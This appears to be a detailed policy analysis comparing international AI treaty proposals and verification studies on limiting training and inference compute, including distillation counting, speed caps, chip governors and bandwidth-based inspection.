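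Much of a laboratory's computing goes to work it never releases. Denain and Wu compared spending on final training runs with total spending on research and development compute at three companies. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. These are shares of money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so the shares of FLOP could be less lopsided. The figures also do not show how much of this work was inference. Even so, a treaty covering only the final runs of released models would leave most of a laboratory's computing unexamined.

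To cover this case, a draft should apply to "running" or "using" a model, as the compute cap treaty of 2023 does, and should state that internal use counts. A laboratory could still run a permitted model as much as it liked. The objection that inference is too scattered to monitor is weaker here, because a laboratory probably does much of this work in the large data centres it uses for training. But it is difficult to distinguish training from other internal use. When a model writes a thousand solutions, that is part of training if an algorithm uses them to update the model's parameters, but not if researchers read them and use the ideas in their next experiment.

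### Inference used to make training data

Ordinary RL is the easiest case to regulate because it is already training, and Ord agrees that inference during training counts towards the EU's threshold. A draft only needs to count rollouts as well as updates, and include the base model in the total. Leaving RL out would have changed the total very little at R1's 5.5%, but would miss about half of the training compute at the ratio xAI described for Grok 4.

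Training compute is harder to count when one model writes the training data for another. DeepSeek used R1's training pipeline to produce about 800,000 examples, averaging some 5,400 tokens, and fine-tuned several smaller models on them, including a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Guo and colleagues report two to three passes through the data, which comes to roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter model. The fine-tuned model reasoned better than the ordinary version of the same model. A cumulative count that follows parameters from one model to the next would include Qwen's pretraining but none of DeepSeek's RL, because the Qwen model was trained on text from DeepSeek's pipeline and inherited none of its parameters.

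A developer could repeat the process. Ord's precedent is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind described in 2017. The program played 25,000 games against itself, using a search through possible moves to play better than its neural network could alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and the improved network guided the search in the next round. Within three days the program could win 100 games to none against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days the network played at about the level of a human professional even without search.

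With a language model, long reasoning would replace search, and each round would train the model to reach the same answers with less reasoning. In October 2025 Ord noted that no laboratory was known to have made this work for language models, and he took that as a reason for doubt. The method could stall after a few rounds, or succeed only in mathematics and programming. If it did work, no single round would need much compute, so a limit on each training run might never apply.

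A treaty would therefore have to add up the compute from all the rounds, the compute used to generate the data, and the compute used to train the model that generated it, which the European Commission leaves out. That would close the gap for Qwen, but the rule would need a boundary. Guo and colleagues found that some web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek had not set out to collect them. If the training compute of the models behind every such page counted, nearly any new model trained on the web could exceed the limit. A workable clause would cover only data that a developer deliberately generates with or obtains from a model, and inspectors would need records of where the data came from.

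## October 2024 to March 2025: three proposals, two with speed limits

A limit on training compute does not limit how fast anyone runs the finished model. Two proposals from this period added a speed limit. *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan of October 2024, would prohibit computing faster than 10^19 FLOP/s. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposed capping the speed of AI outputs at 10^20 FLOP/s. A third proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty of March 2025, relies only on a threshold for development. Aguirre had already proposed a speed limit in November 2023, before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in September 2024, so the idea of limiting inference did not originate with such models.

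### A Narrow Path

Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the 2023 compute cap treaty, directs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. Miotti and colleagues wrote *A Narrow Path* on the assumption that AI could cause human extinction. They looked for a response that would solve the problem for at least twenty years and leave the world stable, without one country imposing it on the rest.

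Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in the revised version of April 2025. The plan requires a licence for training from 10^25 FLOP and prohibits training above 10^27 FLOP. The ban's threshold is a thousand times higher than the one in Miotti's 2023 treaty. The plan also introduces limits on speed, with a licence required from 10^17 FLOP/s and a prohibition above 10^19 FLOP/s.

Koopmanschap and Barten record the speed limits as limits on processing speed, separate from training compute, and do not tie them to either training or inference. Many of the controls they list for the plan act on hardware or its suppliers: a registry of chip locations, identity checks on the customers of computing companies, on-site inspectors, and satellite and power monitoring to find undeclared sites. These controls suit a limit on clusters of chips, whatever the chips are used for. On that reading, the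 plan restricts inference even though it has no specific rule for it. If xAI's 200,000 chips are at least as fast as H100s, its cluster would exceed the ban's threshold twentyfold even if it only answered customers' questions. If the limit covered only training, the same cluster could serve customers freely, and inspectors would have to establish what it was being used for.

The limit on clusters also helps enforce the training limit. The largest legal cluster would need more than three years to perform 10^27 FLOP at full speed, and about eight years at 40% of its rated speed, which gives inspectors a long time to notice the training run. Ten such clusters working together would need about four months at full speed. The plan therefore relies on developers being unable to train one model across several sites, but newer algorithms are making such training easier.

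The licensing thresholds would affect fairly modest projects. The Allen Institute trained its 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with about a tenth of the compute that would require a training licence, but it used up to 1,024 H100s, which together run at ten times the speed at which a cluster would need a licence.

In the plan, Koopmanschap and Barten describe an "Application License", which a developer needs for any modification that increases a model's capability, including post-training, however little compute it uses. For example, Microsoft used very little compute for the RL stage of Phi-4-reasoning, but the aim was to make the model reason better, so that stage would presumably need a licence.

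Deciding what counts as an increase is difficult. Developers nearly always fine-tune a model to improve it at something, and they often learn how much it improved only by testing the result. A regulator must therefore either rely on a forecast or decide after the modified model already exists. The wording is also unclear about inference. Letting a model attempt each problem 1,000 times makes it more capable without changing any parameters. A regulator could reasonably call that a modification, but a threshold on training FLOP would not cover it under any reading.

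### Keep the Future Human

Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. His essay argues that governments should keep AI from becoming superintelligent, and that hard limits on compute are the most practical way to start. Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, but calls it more centralised than his own proposal because it would channel all frontier development through one international body. He expects it to need even more political will.

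The policy chapter, *How to not build AGI*, proposes capping total compute at 10^27 FLOP and speed at 10^20 FLOP/s. Both caps are adjustable and would begin in national law. Developers would have to report the compute they use to train and operate any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. At first they would submit well-documented estimates every quarter. Eventually each output would carry a cryptographic certificate of the compute behind it and the speed at which the system produced it.

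The essay's *Appendixes* describe how this could become an international regime. The United States would ask companies to pause training runs that might exceed the cap, and within about a year would require them to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and the other countries that make advanced chips. A new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee training and inference, and the limits it agreed with the parties would be legally binding in each country.

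Enforcement would rely on the chips. Any closely linked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips. The cluster would report its activity and request a further block of computation, and the governor could stop it by withholding permission. This requirement would apply to both training and inference. A chip could also carry a list of the chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster. Aguirre adds that the system could require approval from several governors, so that no single company or government could decide whether a cluster keeps running.

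Compute also affects liability. Companies would be strictly liable for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so they would pay for harm even if they had not been negligent. A developer could avoid strict liability by keeping both training and operation below thresholds set at least ten times lower than the caps, which means no higher than 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for operation. This would give companies a financial reason to run capable systems more slowly, which none of the other early drafts does.

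### How Aguirre counts compute

The appendices define four terms.

- The *compute causal graph* of an output is the set of all earlier computations whose results could have changed it. It includes training, data preparation and inference. If another AI system produced some of the inputs, the graph includes the computations behind those inputs as well, and so on backwards until it reaches a point where a person made a significant change.
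- *Training Compute* is the total compute in the causal graph of a model.
- *Output Compute* is the total compute in the causal graph of a single output, including the Training Compute of every model that contributed to it.
- The *Inference Compute Rate* is the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the last one.

A fine-tuned model's Training Compute is the original model's Training Compute plus the compute used for fine-tuning and for preparing the data.

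Aguirre's method differs most from other cumulative counts in how it treats distillation, because it adds the compute used to train the larger model that supplied the data. For the Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on text from its R1 pipeline, the total would include Qwen's own training, R1's reinforcement learning, and the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP).

If researchers train several models and discard most of them "on the basis of human judgment", the discarded models don't count toward the total for the model they keep. This exemption would cover much of the experimental work in a project like Olmo, but not the rollouts that an RL algorithm discards, because a program chooses among them and a different rollout could have changed the final parameters. The rule is easy to exploit, because if software trains a hundred models and picks the best, all hundred count, but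 if a researcher picks the same model from the same scores, only one does. As developers hand more of their experiments to AI systems, fewer trials would qualify for the exemption, unless a person signs off on the choice as a formality.

The definition is also hard to apply to ordinary web pages. Aguirre wants a conservative count, so the graph includes a computation unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference. Each computation counts only once, however many pages a chatbot wrote. Even so, if the web contains unedited text from ten unrelated models, each trained with 10^26 FLOP, then any new model that learns from that text, however small, has 10^27 FLOP added to its count. The count stops at a significant human change, which would exclude pages that people had rewritten, but nobody could check this for billions of pages. For models trained on human-created data, Aguirre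 suggests a practical approximation, the training compute as developers normally report it. Most regulators would probably need a similar approximation for the web as a whole.

### A cap on outputs or a cap on training

The policy chapter and the appendices cap slightly different things. The policy chapter limits the total compute "going into any AI model output" to 10^27 FLOP, which is a limit on Output Compute. The appendices apply the same number to training. Their example of a pause covers training runs, and their top risk tier prohibits any model that exceeds 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in inference.

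For a chatbot the difference is small, because for most models a single answer adds a negligible amount of compute to the total. But a model trained with exactly 10^27 FLOP would be legal to build under the appendices and illegal to run under the main text, since its first output would take the total over the limit.

The difference matters for systems that work alone for long periods. An agent that reads its own earlier notes builds each output on its previous ones, so its Output Compute keeps growing until a person makes a significant change. At the maximum permitted speed, a model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP would use the remaining 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days, while a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could continue for about 115 days. Read literally, the main text would therefore limit how much work a system could do without human intervention, which no cap on training could do. Aguirre does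 not present the cap in those terms, and the appendices' version is easier to enforce because an inspector can calculate the total once per model.

It is similarly unclear whether the speed cap covers RL rollouts, which are both outputs and part of training. If it does, it limits how fast a developer can do RL but not pretraining. By Denain and Wu's assumptions, chips achieve only 5–20% of their rated speed in RL, so a cluster of 200,000 H100s would perform between 10^19 and 4 × 10^19 operations per second on rollouts and updates together. That is below the cap, although the cluster's rated speed is twice the cap.

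### What the speed limits allow

The table gives the number of H100s needed to reach each limit. The first count uses the chips' rated speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, which an inspector might use if they knew only the number of chips. The second assumes the chips achieve 40% of that speed.

| Speed | Role in the draft | H100s at rated speed | H100s at 40% | Days to perform 10^27 FLOP at this speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
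| 10^17 FLOP/s | *A Narrow Path*: licence | 100 | 250 | About 116,000 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | Aguirre: reporting | 1,000 | 2,500 | About 11,600 |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | *A Narrow Path*: prohibition | 10,000 | 25,000 | About 1,160 |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | Aguirre: cap | 100,000 | 250,000 | About 116 |

In each proposal, the ratio of total compute to speed is the same for the lower pair of thresholds as for the upper pair. Under Aguirre's thresholds, a cluster takes 116 days to reach the reporting total of 10^25 FLOP at the reporting speed, or 10^27 FLOP at the capped speed. *Keep the Future Human* describes this period as several months of computing.

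That ratio means different things in the two proposals. Aguirre's speed cap applies to inference, so a developer could train on a million H100s and reach 10^27 FLOP in under two weeks at full speed. Only the governor would stop the run there, by blocking further computation. *A Narrow Path*, if it does limit clusters, would make a run of that speed illegal from the start.

### Aguirre's version of 2023

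Aguirre published the first version of the essay in November 2023 as *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*. It already proposed global caps on the total computation that goes into a neural network and on the speed of inference. A revision that mentions news from January 2024, still well before o1, kept both caps. The idea of limiting inference speed therefore did not originate as a response to reasoning models.

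The early essay used placeholders for the limits: N yottaFLOP (N × 10^24 FLOP) for training and M petaFLOP/s (M × 10^15 FLOP/s) for inference. A note about graphics cards used 10 for both N and M, and the middle column below assumes those values.

| | 2023, with the example values | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Inference cap | 10^16 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
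| Registration of training runs | From 10^23 FLOP | From 10^25 FLOP |
| Clusters needing regular remote permission | From 10^16 FLOP/s | From 10^18 FLOP/s |

The 2023 version also counted training compute cumulatively, including data preparation and any existing models that a developer used as ingredients. The formal definitions of the causal graph and the Inference Compute Rate came later. To enforce the speed limit, Aguirre suggested that a system should have to wait a minimum time before taking its next step if the computation behind that step passed a threshold.

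Aguirre thought 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4's training, might mark the boundary between systems that compete with people and systems that surpass them. The example inference limit came from an estimate that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to produce text as fast as a person thinks. Together, the two limits would have kept AI near human level in both ability and speed.

The speed estimate seems to contain a large error. It uses a leaked figure of 560 trillion operations per token for GPT-4. At two operations per parameter, that implies a model with 280 trillion active parameters, far more than any Aguirre describes. The correct figure is probably 560 billion. If so, GPT-4 would need about 4 × 10^12 operations per second to write seven tokens a second, Aguirre's figure for human pace, and a limit of 10^16 would allow about 2,500 times that speed. The hardware rating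 would still be higher than the operations performed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data when they generate text for one user. The effect of a speed limit therefore depends heavily on whether inspectors measure the hardware rating or the operations performed.

Judging by the example values, the training cap rose a hundredfold between the two versions and the inference cap rose ten-thousandfold. Reasoning models may have contributed to the higher inference cap. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and that competent people solve such puzzles in 10 to 100 seconds. To match their speed, o3 would have needed about 10^20 FLOP/s, which equals the new cap. (If the o3 estimate is based on the mistaken figure for GPT-4, it is also too high.) By Aguirre's numbers, a cap at the 2023 example speed would have made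 o3 take more than a day on some puzzles.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues end their review of earlier proposals with their own, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers working above a compute threshold would come under rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine their models, information security and governance, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable, which is the condition the treaty's name refers to.

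Compute has a smaller role in this proposal than in the other two. It determines who is audited, and the audit determines whether work may continue. The review considers how regulators could define unacceptable risk. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a forum summary, gives a precedent from nuclear power, where the US regulator aims to keep a reactor's chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI model, so an audit would depend heavily on judgement.

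The treaty covers development but does not limit inference speed. A developer that passed its audits could run its model on any number of chips. Post-training is part of development in the ordinary sense, and auditors who tested a model after post-training, with a generous inference budget, would see much of what a count of training compute misses. This is an advantage over a fixed cap, but only for models that reach the threshold. A small model that becomes dangerous through distillation or heavy inference might never be audited.

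### Objections to speed limits

A speed limit, like any limit on large clusters, does little to constrain someone who needs only a few very good answers. At Aguirre's cap, a model with 280 billion active parameters could spend 100,000 times the usual compute on a 1,000-token answer and finish in about half a second. Speed limits therefore do not solve the problem of inference compensating for a smaller training run. Aguirre's aim is different, and reasonable. He wants to prevent AI from "operating too quickly", so that people can follow what a system is doing and intervene before it improves itself out of their control.

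A harder problem is that a company could run a thousand separate copies of a system, each slightly slower than the cap. Under Aguirre's definitions, systems that use one another's outputs share a causal graph, so their speeds are added together. But inspectors would have to know which systems exchange messages. Restricting the connections between chips works for training because training a large model needs very fast links, but agents that send each other text need so little bandwidth that they could cooperate across clusters over an ordinary internet connection. *A Narrow Path* has the same weakness if its limit applies to each cluster.

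Speed limits could also restrict harmless services. A popular chatbot may run on far more than 10,000 chips because millions of people use it, although each conversation uses very little compute. The strict definition of the Inference Compute Rate avoids this problem, because one person's conversation doesn't affect another's. But Aguirre suggests approximating the rate by the total speed of the cluster doing the inference, which would treat the whole service as one fast system. Treaty drafters have to choose between a rule that inspectors can check by counting chips and one that exempts ordinary mass use. *A Narrow Path* seems to choose the first, with a limit that would require operators to break up the largest data centres or switch off most of their chips.

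Enforcement also depends on finding the clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect facilities with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which draw around 10 megawatts and usually have distinctive cooling equipment. At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container. The prohibition threshold in *A Narrow Path* is about the lowest that satellites can help to enforce, and its licensing threshold is far lower. Aguirre's cap is ten times the prohibition threshold, and a site of that size would be difficult to hide.

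Aguirre's proposal relies on the supply chain instead of searches, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no measures in it for detecting hidden facilities. A few companies make the chips and the machines that produce them, and Aguirre argues that the relevant chips already have the hardware needed for a first version of the controls. This is persuasive for new chips but less so for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of existing AI chips have no known owner, and nobody could make a hidden cluster install the new firmware.

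The numbers would also need constant revision. Aguirre cites estimates that each year the same computing performance costs about 30% less and the compute needed for a given result in image recognition falls by a factor of 2.5. If the second rate held for general AI, 10^27 FLOP would be enough in five years to do what takes about 10^29 today. Aguirre makes the caps adjustable for this reason, but doubts that they would be useful for long if progress continued at that pace. MIRI notes that researchers know little about how performance depends on the amount of inference compute, so there is no good evidence for choosing 10^20 over 10^19 or 10^21.

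The conversion from chips to FLOP/s is uncertain because it depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Aguirre equates the reporting speed with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s. At 16-bit precision, a B200 is only a little over twice as fast as an H100, so about 450 B200s would match 1,000 H100s. The figure of 100 fits only if the B200s use 4-bit arithmetic. Unless the treaty specifies how to convert between precisions, a company could move above or below the threshold by changing the precision of its calculations.

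Leahy and Alfour want governments to prohibit superintelligence itself. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a later article from ControlAI, they oppose a US ban on new data centres because it would not address the risk directly and would still leave companies able to build dangerous AI. Their argument also applies to speed limits, since a slow system may still be dangerous. Aguirre accepts that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and wants the caps as a backstop to liability and licensing. The practical case for keeping the caps is that a government can measure a cluster's speed, while there is no agreed test for superintelligence.

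Aguirre expects resistance over privacy and surveillance too, and admits that at the national level the scheme resembles nationalising computing. Governors would receive data on how much computing took place but would not see models or their inputs, and outsiders could inspect the monitoring software. This would protect trade secrets fairly well, but it would not settle who may switch off a country's computers. Dividing that power among several governors helps only if each governor trusts enough of the others.

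Governments have begun to consider verifying compute speed. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims about the size and speed of training and inference compute among those that a verification system should be able to confirm.

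## August 2024 to July 2025: verification studies extend from training to deployment

The compute cap treaty of 2023 left its inspection procedures to later negotiation. Akash Wasil, who co-wrote the treaty, returned to the problem with Reed and other colleagues in August 2024. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) describes ten ways to check whether a state is complying with an AI agreement.

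Four more verification studies appeared by July 2025. Each had to assume a treaty rule, because the rule determines what inspectors would need to see. If a treaty limits only the size of training runs, inspectors can leave inference alone once they have confirmed that it is inference. If the treaty also restricts which models people may run, inspectors have to examine the inference itself. The 2024 studies mostly assume a limit on training, while a July 2025 paper from RAND, a US research organisation, also covers deployment.

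### Checks for large training runs

Wasil and colleagues wanted to detect two violations: unauthorised training runs, which exceed an agreed number of FLOP or lack a required licence, and unauthorised data centres, which exceed an agreed limit on computing capacity or networking. They said an agreement might also restrict training data or training algorithms. A rule on algorithms could in principle single out RL, but the paper, published a month before OpenAI announced o1, does not discuss RL or fine-tuning.

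The paper leaves the detection of unauthorised inference to future work. It suggests that states might agree to keep AI out of nuclear systems, military research, or AI research that could set off uncontrolled development. Such rules concern the purpose of inference, which satellite images and electricity meters cannot reveal. When a rule concerns hardware, however, the same methods cover inference with no extra effort. A data centre that exceeds a capacity limit breaks the rule whatever it runs, and an inspector who reads a chip's logs to confirm that it runs only licensed code will also see the inference code.

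In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart (2024) also began with training. They asked how a state could show that its known chips were not taking part in a large training run, by which they meant mainly pretraining. They chose this goal because regulators already used training compute as a rough proxy for danger and because the goal divides neatly into smaller problems. They did not expect the proxy to last. They wrote that substantial danger would probably come from post-training or from inference on existing models, and that a future agreement might have to cover both.

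Scher and Thiergart also wanted a government to be able to confirm that the model a developer deploys is the one it evaluated. A secure part of the chip can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights and code, during the evaluation and again in deployment. If the developer has fine-tuned the model in between, the hashes differ. Developers often change a model between outside testing and release, so Scher and Thiergart suggested a tamper-resistant version history that could show the changes were small. These checks would help enforce the licence that *A Narrow Path* requires for modifications by revealing that someone had modified a model, but they would not show whether the change made it more capable.

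*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines mechanisms, most of them from Scher and Thiergart, into a "Compute Pause Button", a system for stopping training runs above a compute threshold. It does not fix the threshold, but gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of the initial ceilings that proposals use to trigger closer scrutiny, along with 10^20 FLOP/s for clusters. The controls include chips that enforce a FLOP ceiling, limits on the links between chips, and hardware restrictions on deploying models. The system could therefore restrict inference too, although its purpose is to stop anyone from training dangerous models.

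Their method of revising the threshold has a less obvious connection with inference. Regulators would test new models on a broad range of tasks, and could lower the threshold when a model reached a given performance with less compute than the previous best. Suppose a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP matches one that took 10^25, but only when it reasons at length. Testers who allow long reasoning would have grounds to lower the training threshold, even though much of the gain came from inference, while testers who limit it would not. The method needs an agreed inference budget for the tests, or the threshold will depend on how much reasoning the testers allow.

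### Deployment comes into scope

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider rules on the models, data and code created or used in large-scale AI development or deployment. Their examples include allowing developers to deploy powerful models widely only after evaluators have judged the risks manageable, and halting a model that poses unmanageable risks. They explain that developing a halted model further would create a new model, and deploying it further would create new outputs from the risky one. On that reading, fine-tuning and RL would both count as further development. They also sketch a test for training code that looks for a loop that adjusts a model's weights, and they note that common RL algorithms use the same kind of adjustment.

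"Large-scale" means thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. Baker and colleagues avoid an exact figure, but 2,000 H100s at 40% of their rated speed would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in two months, and 5,000 would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 in three. The definition would also cover inference, whether a company serves a popular model on thousands of chips or keeps its model private and runs it on the same scale for its own research. Baker and colleagues list unsafe research among the uses that nobody would discover by testing a company's public products.

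Post-training fits this definition less well. DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours on R1, equivalent to about three days on 2,000 chips. Adding the 2.79 million chip-hours for the V3 base model brings the total to 61 days on 2,000 chips, about the smallest project the definition could cover. So whether R1 counts as large-scale development depends on whether one counts its base model.

The paper also leaves out rules that someone could break with a small amount of compute inside a large project. For example, inspectors might be able to verify a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it. Many rules on fine-tuning could also be broken with a small amount of compute.

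The scheme begins with declarations. Companies and states report their large clusters and what they do with them, and inspectors then have four tasks:

1. confirm that the declared training, inference and other work took place as described;
2. confirm that this work complied with the rules, for example by testing the declared models;
3. confirm that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work;
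4. confirm that nobody has an undeclared large cluster.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers", each of which could in principle support all four tasks. The layers are security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The three that rely on people could start soonest, though nobody knows how reliable they would be. The three technical layers need years of research first. To protect trade secrets, computers that both sides trust would do most of the checking and report little more than whether the developer had complied.

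Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford published a study of similar breadth in the same month. Scher and Thiergart had already pointed to this work for checks on narrow AI systems, which their own report does not cover. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Oxford study includes inspectors, cameras, devices on and around the chips, limits on bandwidth, and cryptographic proof of training. They also find that it is the only one of the five verification studies to include advance approval of training by an authority. Before an RL run, the authority could approve only the problems, the scoring method and the compute budget, since the rollouts would not exist yet.

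### Rules on development and rules on deployment

A treaty with narrower rules needs fewer checks. Baker and colleagues work out which checks several kinds of rule need, and the table applies their reasoning to drafts from earlier years. For every row, verification also requires confidence that there are no hidden clusters.

| Rule | Nearest example among the drafts | What inspectors must confirm about known clusters |
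|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing power | The cluster limits in *A Narrow Path* | Their size |
| Limit on development | Bilge's 2023 ceilings on training | How chip time divides between development and other work, and that the development complied |
| Limit on deployment | The 2023 treaty's ban on running models above 10^24 FLOP | How chip time divides between deployment and other work, and that the deployment complied |
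| Limits on both | The 2023 treaty as a whole; Aguirre's caps | What all the chips did |

If a company with 100,000 H100s declares 70,000 for serving customers and 30,000 for development, inspectors enforcing a limit on training must first confirm that the 70,000 are not doing development work. They can then ignore customers' questions and the model's answers, and examine the training on the other 30,000. If the treaty limits only deployment, inspectors confirm that the 30,000 are not serving anyone and then check a sample of the answers from the 70,000.

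Inspectors can sometimes confirm compliance with a training limit just from the amount of compute used for development. If the company used only 1,000 chips for development, those chips would take about 290 days at 40% of their rated speed to reach 10^25 FLOP, so inspectors could rule out a larger run for most of a year without looking at any training code. The 30,000 chips in the example would reach 10^25 FLOP in under ten days, so inspectors would also have to find out whether the company had done one large run or many small ones, and whether it had built on an earlier model.

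A deployment rule is more intrusive because it concerns the use of a particular model. To enforce the 2023 treaty's ban on running models above 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would need to know which model produced a company's answers and how much compute went into building it. The treaty does not describe how they would find this out. Several drafts also offer countries access to safe models as a reason to join. That promise is much easier to check, because an inspector needs only to confirm that the answers came from the promised model.

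All these divisions of labour depend on telling development from deployment in the first place. The studies suggest three main ways to do it.

### Limited bandwidth between chips

When thousands of chips train one model together, they usually have to exchange gradients, the numbers that show how each parameter should change. Chips that serve customers mostly receive and send text, which takes far less network capacity. To restrict training physically, Scher and Thiergart would have operators arrange their chips in pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links between pods. Inspectors and security cameras could check the wiring without seeing any code. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought this could be ready in less than a year, sooner than most of the technical alternatives.

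For example, a full set of gradients for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model takes up 64 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. A standard data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second can transfer that in 1.3 seconds. At one megabit per second, the slow speed in Scher and Thiergart's example, the transfer takes about six days. That slower link can still carry about 30,000 tokens a second, enough for 600 conversations at 50 tokens a second each.

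That may be too few for a busy service. By the usual rule of thumb, 128 H100s at 40% of their rated speed could process 800,000 tokens a second with this model, although they would generate new text much more slowly. Scher and Thiergart would set each pod's limits according to its declared work, and they accept that the limits might rule out images and video.

This suits a treaty that regulates training and leaves inference unrestricted. It also leaves long reasoning unrestricted, because a model's intermediate steps can stay inside the pod. A treaty could use the same equipment to restrict inference by making the pods smaller. At 16-bit precision, Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model takes up about 810 gigabytes, more than the memory of a server with eight H100s. A company with four-chip pods could not run such a model efficiently.

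Scher and Thiergart wanted the bandwidth limits to make a large training run take about a hundred times as long, but warned that progress in distributed training could reduce the effect. The method also reveals little about smaller runs. Post-training for the Olmo reasoning model took about 97,000 chip-hours, which a single pod could complete in 32 days. Bandwidth limits therefore distinguish only very large training runs, and a treaty that limits post-training would need an additional check.

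### Workload classification

Sensors can sometimes tell what kind of work a chip is doing without access to the code. When a language model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy and draws a lot of power. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip spends more time waiting for data from memory. Training usually produces a different pattern of power use and network traffic. NVIDIA set a partial precedent with graphics cards designed to recognise when they were being used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Wasil and colleagues cite these cards as the closest existing example of a chip that detects a forbidden use.

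Scher and Thiergart doubt that outside measurements alone would satisfy a government that distrusts its rival, so they propose giving inspectors temporary access to the code. An inspector would watch an approved job, such as inference with a particular model, and record the chips' power draw and network traffic as a baseline. After that, the inspector would check only the measurements, and would ask to see the code again if the measurements drifted from the baseline. This would suit a stable commercial service, but it would work much less well for a research cluster, where the work changes constantly and inspectors would have to keep returning.

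Baker and colleagues treat classification as a supporting method. A cloud company could use it to report how much of a customer's chip time went to training and how much to inference, a distinction that a narrower rule depends on. But classification cannot show whether the training or inference was of a permitted kind.

A more permanent solution would be to build the distinction between training and inference into the hardware. Some manufacturers already sell chips designed for inference, but Scher and Thiergart noted that some of these can train models reasonably well. They estimated that chips unsuitable for training would take one to four years to develop.

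### Rerunning declared work

In Shavit's 2023 scheme, inspectors repeat a sample of the declared training. Baker and colleagues extend this idea to inference. A company would keep its prompts and outputs for a while, and inspectors would rerun a random sample of the prompts on the declared model, using a computer that both sides trust. If the outputs match, the company probably ran the model it declared. A deployment rule needs a check like this because a safety evaluation is of little use if the company then serves a different model.

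The comparison takes some care because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The software deliberately chooses among likely tokens at random, and results also vary when chips add rounded numbers in a different order or a server groups requests differently. Baker and colleagues recommend recording the random choices and the groupings, and converting the model's weights to whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order. They conclude that exact repetition is feasible.

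Privacy is a more serious objection. Some AI companies promise certain customers that they will not store their prompts, and this check requires someone to store them. The paper suggests keeping the prompts for only a few days, letting large customers hold their own records, and exempting small users. It estimates that storage adds only about 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model. A limit that covers only training raises fewer of these problems, because developers usually keep their training data anyway.

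Inspectors would then add up the work they had confirmed and compare the total with what the chips could have done. This comparison is difficult because, as Baker and colleagues report, AI chips may achieve anything from under 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed, depending on the task. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a developer declares a run of 10^25 FLOP, but the chips actually perform 1.5 × 10^25. Both figures are accurate, but if a treaty sets its limit at 1.2 × 10^25 without specifying which one counts, the developer and the inspector could disagree about whether the run was legal.

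### Why reinforcement learning is hard to place

Writing rollouts is inference, so a sensor that classifies the chips doing it as inference chips is correct. The work becomes part of training only when the text is later used to train a model, possibly on other chips. Baker and colleagues consider the distinction between training and inference too coarse for most of the rules they discuss, especially if models come to write more of their own training data. Chips built only for inference could still write rollouts, so using such chips does not rule out a contribution to training.

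Bandwidth limits work better against large RL runs, because the chips that generate rollouts need the new weights after each update. Scher and Thiergart would let a pod use its fast link briefly, perhaps once every 48 hours, to load a new model. DeepSeek updated R1-Zero 10,400 times, which would take 57 years at one update every 48 hours. A treaty could therefore allow inference in pods with slow links and require developers to do large RL runs in clusters declared for development.

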